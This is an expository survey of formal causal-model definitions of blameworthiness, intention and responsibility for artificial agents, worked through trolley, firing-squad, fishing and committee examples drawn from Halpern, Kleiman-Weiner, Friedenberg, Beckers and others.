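# Formal definitions of blameworthiness, intention and foreseeability for artificial agents

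## The question and the causal models used to state it

In law and ordinary morality, blame for a harmful action depends partly on whether the person who took it meant the harm, merely expected it, or ought to have expected it. Over the past few decades, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to define these distinctions mathematically so that they can be applied to machines as well as people. Each proposal uses what an agent could have done, what it believed and what it wanted to determine whether it intended a particular outcome, or how blameworthy it is for that outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that machine-learning researchers tend to avoid claims about what their systems intend, and instead write that a system behaves as if it were pursuing some incentive, without making clear what that means.

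The usual test case is the trolley problem, from moral philosophy. Philippa Foot devised it, and Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave it the form that matters here. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Thomson thought it permissible for the bystander to throw the switch. In her loop variant, the side track curves back towards the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because the man on the side track is heavy enough for his body to stop it.

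Thomson illustrated the difference by supposing that the one man vanished just before the bystander acted. In the first case the bystander could still save the five, but in the loop the rescue would fail because it depends on the man being there. She still doubted that an extra piece of track could make a major moral difference, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) report in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Thomson later changed her mind about the basic case and argued in 2008 that a bystander should not turn the trolley.

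Suppose a planning program controls the switch. It works out the effects of each available action and picks one. It predicts that if it pulls the lever, five people will live and one man will die, with or without the loop. This list of predicted effects doesn't show which of them the program intended, that is, which ones it pulled the lever to bring about.

That question is easily confused with what the agent caused, what it foresaw, and what it is to blame for. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) separates cause from blame with the example of a doctor whose drug kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor may not be to blame if the doctor had no idea that the drug harms people with high blood pressure, although a court might care more about what the doctor should have known. In the second example, a firing squad of ten marksmen shoots a prisoner. One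 rifle has live bullets and nine have blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which is loaded. Only one marksman causes the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10 on the paper's measure, because as far as he knew when he fired, he had a one in ten chance of being the killer.

An agent can also foresee an outcome without intending it. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He foresees the loss of the car, but it is not part of his reason for lighting the fire. An outcome that the agent expects but does not act to bring about is a foreseen side effect. Logicians have found it surprisingly hard to exclude such effects from what an agent intends. If a logic of intention implies that agents intend everything they know will follow from what they intend, then Bob intends to destroy the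 car. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) discusses this difficulty as "the problem of side-effects".

### Causal models

Deciding whether an agent is blameworthy, intended an outcome or could have foreseen it requires working out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, structural equations are currently the most popular way to connect causes with such counterfactuals. Most of the definitions in this field use them.

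A causal model is a set of variables together with equations saying how each depends on the others. For the basic trolley case Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need three variables. A is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not. O₁ is 1 if the five die, and O₂ is 1 if the one man dies. Two equations connect them:

O₁ = 1 − A

O₂ = A

If the agent leaves the lever alone (A = 0), the five die and the one survives. If the agent pulls it (A = 1), the five survive and the one dies. Each equation has the cause on the right and the effect on the left, and can't be read in the other direction. O₂ = A means that pulling the lever kills the man, not that his death from some other cause would pull the lever.

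Some things lie outside the model's control, such as whether the lever works. Let L be 1 if it does and 0 if it jams. The equations become O₁ = 1 − (A × L) and O₂ = A × L, and no equation determines L itself. A causal model together with values for all such outside variables is a setting. Settings matter because the models in this literature contain no circles of causation: one can solve the equations in order, and once the agent has chosen an action, each setting fixes a single value for every variable. (Ward and colleagues use the word "setting" for the outside values alone, which amounts to the same thing when the equations stay fixed.)

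The other tool is the intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value while leaving every other equation in place. An intervention on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates interventions with a gas grill. The knob is on high, so the gas level is high, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If an intervention sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the knob and the gas level stay high.

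Interventions can also create situations that the original equations rule out. In the trolley model with a working lever, setting A to 1 and then O₂ to 0 gives a case where the agent pulls the lever and both the five and the man on the side track survive. We need to consider this case to ask whether the agent would still have pulled the lever if the man had been certain to live. Several definitions of intention depend on questions of this kind.

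### Actual cause

As a quick test for causation, lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened but for the act. This but-for test works in the basic trolley case but fails in a well-known example about two children. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy also has a rock, and would have thrown it and hit the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers. Since the bottle would have broken anyway, the test implies that Suzy's throw didn't cause it to break, which hardly anyone thinks is right.

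Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by holding some facts fixed while the suspected cause changes. Later work on blame and intention uses the version in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Here M is a model, u gives the values of its outside variables, and φ is the outcome. [X ← x′] φ means that φ would hold if one intervened to set X to x′. X = x is an actual cause of φ in the setting (M, u) when three conditions hold.

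1. Both things happened: X = x and φ are true in (M, u).
2. Some set of variables W, frozen at the values w that they in fact had, makes the outcome depend on X. For some other value x′, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words: change X, hold W where it was, and φ fails to happen.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions. (Otherwise, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would count as its cause as well.)

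In Suzy's case, let ST be 1 if she throws, BT be 1 if Billy throws and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. Billy throws exactly when Suzy does not, so BT = 1 − ST, and the bottle shatters if either of them throws. The actual values are ST = 1, BT = 0 and BS = 1. If we set only ST to 0, BT becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters, which is why the but-for test failed. If we also hold BT at its actual value of 0, nobody throws and the bottle does not shatter. So [ST ← 0, BT ← 0] (BS = 0) holds, and Suzy's throw is a cause.

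The test's result depends on which variables the modeller includes, as a small change to the story shows. Both children now throw, and Suzy's rock arrives first. In a model with only ST, BT and BS, nothing distinguishes the two throws, so the test makes each of them part of a joint cause. A richer model adds variables for whose rock hits, with Billy's hitting only if Suzy's does not. If "Billy's rock hits" is held at 0, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw but still breaks without Billy's. Only Suzy's throw is then a cause, as most people would say.

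Counterexamples have led to two revisions of the test. The original 2001 version allowed circumstances that had not occurred, such as Billy keeping his rock when he had really thrown it, and needed a further clause to stop his throw from counting as a cause. A revision followed in 2005, and then the 2015 version, which permits freezing variables only at their actual values and is stricter than both earlier versions. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and that the most one can show is that it is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that no analysis so far matches intuition in every case. This is a limited problem for the accounts of blame and intention because, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note, one could use a different counterfactual definition of cause without changing the rest of their framework.

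### What the agent believed and wanted

A setting describes how things are. An agent about to act seldom knows which setting it is in, and it may also be unsure of the equations. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore describe the agent by an epistemic state (Pr, K, U). K is the set of settings the agent considers possible, Pr is the agent's probability distribution over those settings before it acts, and U is a utility function, which gives a number for how good or bad the agent finds each complete way things could turn out.

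Suppose the agent at the switch thinks the lever has a 0.9 chance of working and assigns each death a utility of −1. If it pulls the lever, one person dies if the lever works and five die if it fails, so the expected utility of pulling is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.4. Doing nothing has an expected utility of −5. The slogan of expected utility theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so this agent pulls the lever.

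Most of the formal definitions of intention assume an agent that follows the rule. They do so because they depend on what the agent would have done if its action had made no difference to some outcome, which nobody can observe directly. Given the probabilities, the utilities and a rule for choosing, one can calculate it by intervening on the outcome, recalculating the expected utilities and checking whether the choice changes.

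People's moral judgements seem to be sensitive to what an agent stands to gain or lose. In experiments that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite, more people accepted pulling the lever as the number of people on the main track rose, and they accepted it more readily to save the agent's brother than to save a stranger. This supports giving utility a place in the theory, but it is far from showing that people maximise it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents do not have complete probabilities and utilities in mind, and that constructing them takes real computational work. They also doubt that maximising expected utility is always the right rule, and suggest trying others, such as maximin, which picks the act whose worst result is least bad.

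A program that searches for the plan with the highest score fits the assumption almost by construction. Language models are a harder case, because no one wrote a utility function into them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports forced-choice experiments on 23 models, in which a utility function described the preferences of larger models more accurately. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) replicates the basic finding in seven newer models, where utilities fitted to some of a model's choices between outcomes predicted its other choices with an average accuracy of 0.944. But the paper's subject is a gap between those utilities and what the models do. The definitions of intention require that a model act to bring about the outcome it prefers, and consistent answers about which outcome is better are thus weak evidence that it does.

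### Looking back and looking ahead

Some of these judgements depend on what happened, and others only on what the agent believed beforehand. Suppose the agent pulls the lever but it jams, so the five die and the man on the side track survives. The pull caused no one's death. But given what the agent believed beforehand, pulling the lever raised the probability of the man's death from 0 to 0.9, and the jam doesn't change that.

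Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner classify their own concepts as retrospective or prospective. Actual cause is retrospective, since it concerns events that took place. Their degree of blameworthiness is prospective and starts from figures like the 0.9. Intending an action is retrospective, because the agent must have performed it, but intending an outcome by acting is prospective, so an agent can intend an outcome that never occurs. Ward and colleagues define the slightly different concept of intentionally causing an outcome in a particular setting, and prove that whenever an agent does this, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome. Their theorem uses the agent's own model of the world, so an agent with false beliefs may satisfy the definition without having caused the outcome in reality.

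A machine deciding what to do can use only prospective judgements, whereas an inquiry after an accident can use both prospective and retrospective ones. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite work by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but also consider the resulting harm when judging whether the agent deserves punishment. Foreseeability is a prospective judgement, but the relevant beliefs may be ones the agent should have held and did not.

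Intention has no agreed definition, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that one standard textbook called the attempt to find one "the road to hell". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that an agent intends the outcomes its choice depended on, and they measure blame separately, as avoidable risk discounted by the cost of avoiding it. Ward and colleagues look for the specific outcomes that gave the agent its reason to act. A third approach follows the philosopher Michael Bratman and treats intention as commitment to a plan. Criminal lawyers add a category for side effects that the agent knew were virtually certain, and the doctrine of double effect, a principle of Catholic moral theology, permits some harms as side effects that it forbids as means.

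## Blame as avoidable risk weighed against the cost of avoiding it

An agent that could have avoided a harm at little cost is usually more to blame for it than one that could have avoided it only at great cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner formalize this as a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. It depends on how much more likely the agent's action made the harm than an available alternative would have, and on how much more the alternative would have cost.

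To measure the risk, suppose the agent does a when it could have done a′, and let φ be the bad outcome. Then

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

Here Pr(φ if a) is the probability, before the agent acts, that an intervention setting its action to a would result in φ. The probabilities can be the agent's own or the ones it ought to have had. If a′ is no safer than a, δ is 0.

Cost is harder to define, because an epistemic state assigns utilities only to complete outcomes, not to single features such as effort or danger. The modeller therefore marks some variables as action-cost variables, which describe what doing the action involves, such as how difficult, dangerous or distressing it is. For each setting the agent considers possible, one changes only these variables to the values they would have if the agent did a, and calculates how far utility drops. The cost c(a) is the average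 drop, weighted by the probability of each setting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require that changing the cost variables in this way never increases utility, and that leaving some of them out never raises an action's cost.

The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, relative to a′, is

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The fraction is 1 if a′ costs no more than a, and it shrinks as the cost of a′ rises above that of a. The modeller chooses N, which must be higher than the cost of any available action. As N grows, costs matter less and the result approaches δ. The overall degree of blameworthiness of a for φ is the highest value of db across all alternatives.

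Suppose an agent picks an action that costs nothing and has a 0.7 probability of doing harm. A second action would have cost 4 and reduced the probability to 0.1, and a third would have cost 9 and removed the risk.

| | Alternative costing 4 | Alternative costing 9 |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 |
| db with N = 10 | 0.6 × 6/10 = 0.36 | 0.7 × 1/10 = 0.07 |
| db with N = 100 | 0.6 × 96/100 = 0.576 | 0.7 × 91/100 = 0.637 |

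The agent's blameworthiness is 0.36 when N = 10, for neglecting the lower-cost precaution, and 0.637 when N = 100, for neglecting the higher-cost one. At N = 39, neglecting either precaution gives about 0.54, and above that value the higher-cost precaution determines the agent's blameworthiness.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to differ between situations and call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective", but they give no procedure for choosing it. The rule that N must exceed every cost also has the odd effect that an alternative nobody would seriously consider can raise the agent's score. If a third alternative of this kind, with a cost of 99, is added to the example, N must be above 99. At N = 100 the score is 0.637 instead of 0.36, although the two reasonable alternatives are unchanged.

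*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies a version of the measure to decisions that people and AI systems make together. It changes the discount, reducing blame by the efficiency that the chosen action gained over a reference action.

### Three test cases

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduce the cost term with a story about Bob, who could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob did nothing and Tom died. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, so δ is as high as it can be, yet few people would blame him. If Bob's death has a cost of 95 and N is 100, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.05. If N is 1,000, it is 0.905. The result therefore matches most people's judgment only if the modeller picks an N close to the cost of dying. Bob's blameworthiness can't reach zero, because N is always larger than the cost.

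The next case shows why Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame for a particular outcome. If the agent leaves a lever alone, six people die. If it pulls the lever, five of them still die, but the sixth has only a 0.2 probability of dying. Pulling is better, yet an agent that does nothing isn't blameworthy for the five deaths, because it could not have prevented them. For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. They compare this to a prosecutor deciding which outcomes to charge a defendant with.

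The hardest case comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for things they could not have avoided. Jones poisons Smith's drink, and Smith dies. Black, who also wanted Smith dead, was watching. If Jones had not used the poison, Black would have handed him a gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith. The poisoning is an actual cause of the death, because Smith survives if we remove the poison while still assuming that Black didn't step in. But Jones's blameworthiness depends on what he expected. If he thought Black's backup plan had a probability p of succeeding, then δ = 1 − p. If Jones had never heard of Black, p is 0 and his score is 1. If p is 0.75, his score is 0.25. If he was certain that Smith would die anyway, his score is 0, even though he killed Smith intentionally.

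Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable. They compare the case to that of a man who votes for a candidate whom the army will install whatever the result, and they add that nobody could be entirely certain the army would succeed. This doesn't help much with the poisoner, because a Jones who is 99 percent sure of Black's plan still gets a blame score of only 0.01 for a deliberate killing. The low score is easier to accept in the election case, perhaps because voting isn't wrong in itself.

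### Blame without intention

The formula has no term for the agent's intention. In the basic trolley case, with a lever that is sure to work, δ for the one man's death is 1. Leaving the lever alone takes no effort, so the fraction is also 1, and an agent who pulls it is fully blameworthy for the man's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state this result, but add that the agent clearly meant to save five people and not to kill one. The score is the same in the loop variant, where saving the five depends on the trolley hitting the man.

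By the same calculation, an agent that leaves the lever alone is fully blameworthy for the five deaths (a score of 1), assuming pulling it would have been easy. The number of victims doesn't affect the score. A planning program at the switch would therefore score 1 for some bad outcome whatever it did, so it could not choose between its options by minimizing these scores.

They answer that blameworthiness is only one component of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention. They give no rule for combining it with intention because they think it is unclear how to do so. They also concede that other writers might call their notion "responsibility", since some people would say that the person who pulled the lever is responsible for the death but not to blame for it. The psychologist Bernard Weiner drew a similar distinction, and they suggest that what he calls blame roughly corresponds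 to blameworthiness and intention together.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define praise differently from blame. Suppose Bob does nothing and Tom lives. Since Bob could have shot Tom, the formula for blame would give Bob a score of 1 for Tom's survival, but it would be strange to praise him for that. They therefore compare a praiseworthy act only with a default action, typically doing nothing. They also want praise to rise with the cost of the act, and they set it to 0 if the agent did not intend the good outcome. Their definition of blame doesn't require intention, because people often blame others for harm they didn't intend.

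### Harm that no one could have prevented alone

The measure has a problem when many agents do harm together. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives an example in which 100 fishermen live by a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, decides that restraint is pointless, and overfishes too, so the fish die out.

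One man's overfishing affects whether the fish die out only if exactly nine of the others overfish. If he thinks each of them is as likely to overfish as not, the probability of that is about three in a billion billion, so his degree of blameworthiness is practically 0, and so is everyone else's. We can't fault their beliefs either, since they turned out to be true. Yet the fishermen together destroyed the lake's fish and could have chosen not to.

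Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this problem. Treated as a single agent, the fishermen would have a degree of blameworthiness close to 1, but that leaves open how to divide it among them. They suggested using an older measure, from Chockler and Halpern, designed for outcomes with many contributors. An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other votes would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each vote for the winner is already decisive and has a degree of 1. An event that did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

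Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility across the settings that the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. Each marksman in their firing squad has a degree of blame of 1/10 under this definition. If each fisherman at the lake is certain that all the others will overfish, ninety of the others would have to hold back before his own choice mattered, so his degree of blame is 1/91, which is small but not negligible. The hundred fishermen's degrees of blame add up to about 1.1, so they are not shares of a single amount of blame.

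The two measures can differ widely for one agent too. In one of Chockler and Halpern's versions of the rock-throwing story, Suzy considers four situations equally likely before she throws:

- Billy has already broken the bottle, so her responsibility is 0.
- Their rocks hit it at the same moment, which makes it 1/2.
- Her rock hits just before his, which makes it 1.
- Billy doesn't throw, which also makes it 1.

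Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8. The bottle would have survived without her throw only in the last situation, so her throw raised the probability of its breaking by 1/4. Leaving costs aside, that increase is her degree of blameworthiness on the later definition. The older measure, degree of blame, also counts situations in which she caused the damage but somebody else would have caused it anyway.

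Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions. They accept that President Truman was partly to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but say that judging whether he acted wrongly would also require considering his alternatives. They also point out that their measure gives the same degree, 1, to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although voters in the larger election may feel that responsibility was more widely spread. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), researchers who used the measure in 2016 to explain the answers to database queries found that it ranked causes unintuitively and replaced it with a measure of causal effect.

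### Dividing a group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern argue that a group's blame should depend on how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate. The fishermen deserve little blame for the collapse if they share no language and cannot communicate, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing.

Modelling every meeting, law and threat that might have brought about an agreement would be very difficult, so Friedenberg and Halpern leave out these details. Let E₁ be the epistemic state that describes the situation as it stands, and E₂ one that the group G could have brought about by coordinating. The cost c(G, E₂) covers the effort of coordinating and what the members' own actions would then cost them. The group's blameworthiness relative to E₂ is

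gb(G, E₁, E₂, φ) = δ(E₁, E₂, φ) × (N − max(c(G, E₂) − c(G, E₁), 0)) / N

where δ is how much likelier φ is under E₁ than under E₂, or 0 if it is no likelier. As before, one takes the highest value over all the alternatives, here every E₂ that the group could have reached at a finite cost. A larger group can never have a lower score than a smaller one inside it, because it can do whatever its members could have done without the rest.

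To divide the blame among individuals they use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to share the gains from cooperation. Imagine the members joining the group one at a time in a random order. Each arrival raises the group's blameworthiness by some amount, possibly 0, and a member's share is the average of that amount over all possible orders. Suppose Ann could have prevented a harm with the help of either Ben or Cat, at negligible cost, but Ben and Cat could have done nothing without her. In four of the six possible orders it is Ann's arrival that makes prevention possible, so her share is 2/3. Ben and Cat get 1/6 each. In symbols, for n agents, member j's share is the sum, over all groups G that include j, of

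((|G| − 1)! × (n − |G|)! / n!) × (gb(G) − gb(G without j))

Friedenberg and Halpern justify using the Shapley value with three requirements. The members' shares must add up to the blame of the whole group, and they must not depend on what the agents are called. If a member adds at least as much blame to every group in one scenario as in a second, the member's share must also be at least as large in the first. H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. In the lake example, fishermen with identical powers and costs would each get one hundredth of the group's blame.

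The main example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill everyone thinks is worth passing. Members 1 to 5 vote no, partly to please their constituents, and the bill fails. Member 1 had believed that each of the other six had a 60 percent chance of voting yes. She also thought that any n members could use social pressure to raise each colleague's chance by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost a further 2,000. Each member's blame score depends on that member's own beliefs and costs.

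| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blame | Member's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Changing her own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds 3n points, not 5n | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs 150n, not 100n | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | Others have a 40 percent chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | She votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

The figure of 0.390 assumes that all seven apply pressure and member 1 still votes no. The others' chance of voting yes rises from 60 to 95 percent, which lowers the bill's probability of failing by 0.453, at a cost of 700. Friedenberg and Halpern don't give their value of N, but 5,000 reproduces their results: 0.453 × (5,000 − 700)/5,000 = 0.390. A group's blame and an individual's can move in opposite directions, as they do for member 3. She thinks pressure works less well, so the group could have done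 less to prevent the failure, but her own vote matters more and her share of the blame rises slightly.

Member 1's Shapley share of 0.073 is less than half her degree of blameworthiness under the original definition, if voting yes is her only alternative. Her vote decides the result if exactly three of the other six vote yes, which she estimates has a probability of 0.276. Changing her vote costs 2,000, so her degree of blameworthiness is 0.276 × 3,000/5,000 = 0.166. Dividing the group's blame reduces the blame of a committee member who might well have changed the result by herself, although it also gives some to a fisherman who could have changed nothing alone.

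Some philosophers would object to dividing a group's blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility sometimes can't be divided this way, just as one can't say how much each ingredient contributes to the taste of a stew. Courts don't always divide blame either. Where two wrongdoers are jointly and severally liable, the victim can recover the full damages from either. Friedenberg and Halpern think this reflects considerations other than blame, such as making sure the victim receives the money. In their view, degrees of blame may still matter when the wrongdoer who paid tries to recover part of the money from the other.

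Other researchers treat responsibility as yes-or-no: an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy to prevent it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) points out that in group decisions this often leaves nobody responsible, which is called a responsibility gap. One remedy is to hold the group responsible. Another is to design decision procedures without such gaps, and *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines a procedure as gap-free if at least one agent is responsible however it ends. Work in this area also uses the Shapley value. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a version for games in which players have incomplete knowledge but the effects of actions are certain.

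### Beckers's alternative

Suppose all ten marksmen in a firing squad have live bullets and each is certain that the others will shoot. None of them raises the probability of the prisoner's death, so if blame is defined as avoidable risk, none is blameworthy for it. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, considers it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible for such a death.

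Beckers holds that an agent is responsible for an outcome only if its action caused the outcome (the causal condition) and it believed it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently (the epistemic condition). He also requires that the agent had control over its action, but he assumes that an AI system meets this requirement when its program is running correctly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner did not fully define responsibility, but they suggested the Halpern–Pearl test for causation, and their δ can serve as an epistemic condition. Beckers disputes both the causal test and the epistemic condition.

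He argues against the causal test with a story about a prisoner and two guns. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't pull the trigger. C shoots the prisoner, but would have held fire if B had pulled the trigger. Loading a gun that nobody fired should not count as a cause of the death, but the Halpern–Pearl test makes it part of a joint cause. If A had left the gun unloaded and B had pulled the trigger, C would have held fire and the prisoner would have lived. Neither change alone would have saved him.

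The test can also miss causes. A gang leader orders his followers to join him in shooting someone, and they all fire at once. Any one of the shots would have been enough to kill. The followers do whatever the leader does, so the victim would have lived if the leader had not fired. The test therefore counts only the leader's action as a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour, who devised the example, called this result morally intolerable.

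Beckers proposes a different test, which adds a counterfactual condition to an older idea known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A set of events is sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees the outcome whatever else happens. Under NESS, an event directly causes the outcome if it belongs to a sufficient set of events that all took place and the set would not be sufficient without it. An event can also cause the outcome indirectly, through a path of such steps. Beckers also requires that some alternative to the event would not have led to the outcome by the same path or part of it. Each follower's shot passes the test, but A's loading fails because the only sufficient set that needs it also includes B's shot, which never took place.

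These examples count against a particular test for causation, but they don't affect the degree of blameworthiness, since its formula contains no such test. The objection to the epistemic condition is more serious. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed in 2012 that this condition should depend on whether the agent could have lowered the probability of *causing* the outcome. This handles the firing squad, because each marksman could have made sure that his own shot didn't kill the prisoner, but Beckers shows that it fails in other cases.

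Two switches are wired to a bomb with three detonators. The first detonator works if only switch 1 is on, the second if only switch 2 is on, and the third whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin who controls switch 2 thinks there is a 0.6 probability that his colleague will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, which makes the explosion certain. His colleague leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes. The assassin is surely responsible, because he raised the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. Yet he also lowered the probability that he would cause it from 0.6 to 0.4. With switch 2 on, he causes the explosion only if switch 1 is off, which has a probability of 0.4. With switch 2 off, he would have caused it if switch 1 was on, which has a probability of 0.6, because his inaction would have let the first detonator work and so counted as a cause.

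Beckers therefore ranks the two considerations. An agent whose action caused an outcome is responsible for it if some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. The agent is also responsible if an alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. The bomber meets the first condition and the marksmen meet the second.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which compares the agent's action with an alternative. Among the actions that make the outcome least likely, the alternative is one that makes the agent least likely to cause it. The degree is how much the agent's action raises the probability of the outcome relative to the alternative, plus α times any rise in the probability that the agent causes it. Beckers leaves the weight α open. The bomber's degree is 0.4, and each marksman's is α. A lone assassin who was sure to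 kill has a degree of 1 + α, so the degree can exceed 1.

The formula has no term for cost. Beckers regards responsibility as weaker than blame and a precondition for it, and says that a definition of blame would also have to consider whether the outcome was harmful, what avoiding it would have cost, and possibly what the agent intended. His definition and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's therefore measure somewhat different things. They still disagree about the marksmen, because Beckers holds that nobody can be blameworthy without being responsible, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition may give a score of 0 to a man who knowingly helps to shoot a prisoner.

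### Learning the numbers from data

All these measures need probabilities, and the degree of blameworthiness also needs utilities. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, tried to learn both from records of decisions. They used a type of model that combines a probability distribution over yes-or-no variables with logical rules and computes probabilities quickly. To infer utilities, they assumed that people choose an option with a probability proportional to its expected utility.

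One of Hammond and Belle's three tests gave reason to doubt that assumption. In data from a game about managing a team, they found no clear positive relationship between how often players used a strategy and how happy the players said they were with the result. Hammond and Belle suspect that the strategies players reported had little influence on their results, and don't think the data refute the assumption.

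They also surveyed people about variants of the trolley problem in which the switch worked only 60 percent of the time, and trained a model on the answers. In one query, 100 people are on the main track, and the agent can't tell whether those on the side track are strangers or its own family. When the probability that they were family rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the model's blame score for killing the family by throwing the switch rose from 0.264 to 0.554. Its score for letting the 100 die by doing nothing fell from 0.153 to 0.110, because the cost of diverting the trolley had risen. Both changes are in the expected direction. But with a switch that unreliable, throwing it can't raise the probability of the family's death by more than 0.18 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. The scores for killing the family are well above these limits, which suggests that the model had learned the wrong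 odds for the switch from only 360 survey answers.

The degree of blameworthiness also depends on what counts as a cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had in mind features of the action, such as effort and danger, whereas Hammond and Belle include every outcome that affects utility. In the basic trolley case, with a utility of −1 for each death, leaving the lever alone would cost 4 more than pulling it under Hammond and Belle's definition. With N = 6, the agent who pulls the lever would have a degree of blameworthiness of (6 − 4)/6, or 1/3, for the man's death, instead of 1. Hammond and Belle checked that their scores were 0 where they should be and higher where blame seemed greater, but did not ask people how much blame they would assign.

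## Intention as what the choice depended on

On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, an agent that turns the trolley to save five people has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for the death of the man on the side track. So does an agent that turns it because it wants the man dead. But if turning the trolley had made no difference to whether the man died, the first agent would still have turned it, while the second would have had no reason to. One view defines intention by this contrast alone, so an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

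The definitions built on this idea assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so one can calculate what it would have done.

### The influence-diagram version

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, formalized this idea using influence diagrams, which are networks of nodes with arrows running from causes to effects. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, state nodes represent what happens, and utility nodes hold values that sum to the agent's total utility. A policy fixes a choice at every decision node, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility, σ*. Departing from a default choice, such as leaving a switch alone, slightly reduces the agent's utility.

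The definition first picks out a single "best foreseen outcome", F, which gives a value to every node:

F = the outcome ζ with the highest value of U(ζ) × P(ζ if the agent follows σ*)

It then separates the parts of F that the agent intended from the rest. A set of nodes I, with the values they have in F, is an intention if removing I from the diagram would change the optimal policy and removing any smaller part of I would not.

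In the basic trolley case, the paper assigns a utility of 5 to saving the five and −1 to the man's death. Without the nodes for the five, the agent would not throw the switch, because doing so would bring only losses. The agent would still throw it if the nodes for the man were removed instead, because it would still gain 5. The agent therefore intends to save the five, and the man's death is a side effect.

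The definition also covers plans with several steps. In a variant of the trolley problem with two switches, one person is on the main track and five are on the side track. The first switch sends the trolley onto the side track, and a second switch further along can send it from there onto an empty one. An agent that throws the first switch, planning to throw the second, will kill nobody. According to the definition, it intends to throw the second switch and to save all six people. It would not throw the first switch if the one person weren't there, and it would not throw the second if the five weren't there. It intends to save the five even though they were in no danger until it threw the first switch.

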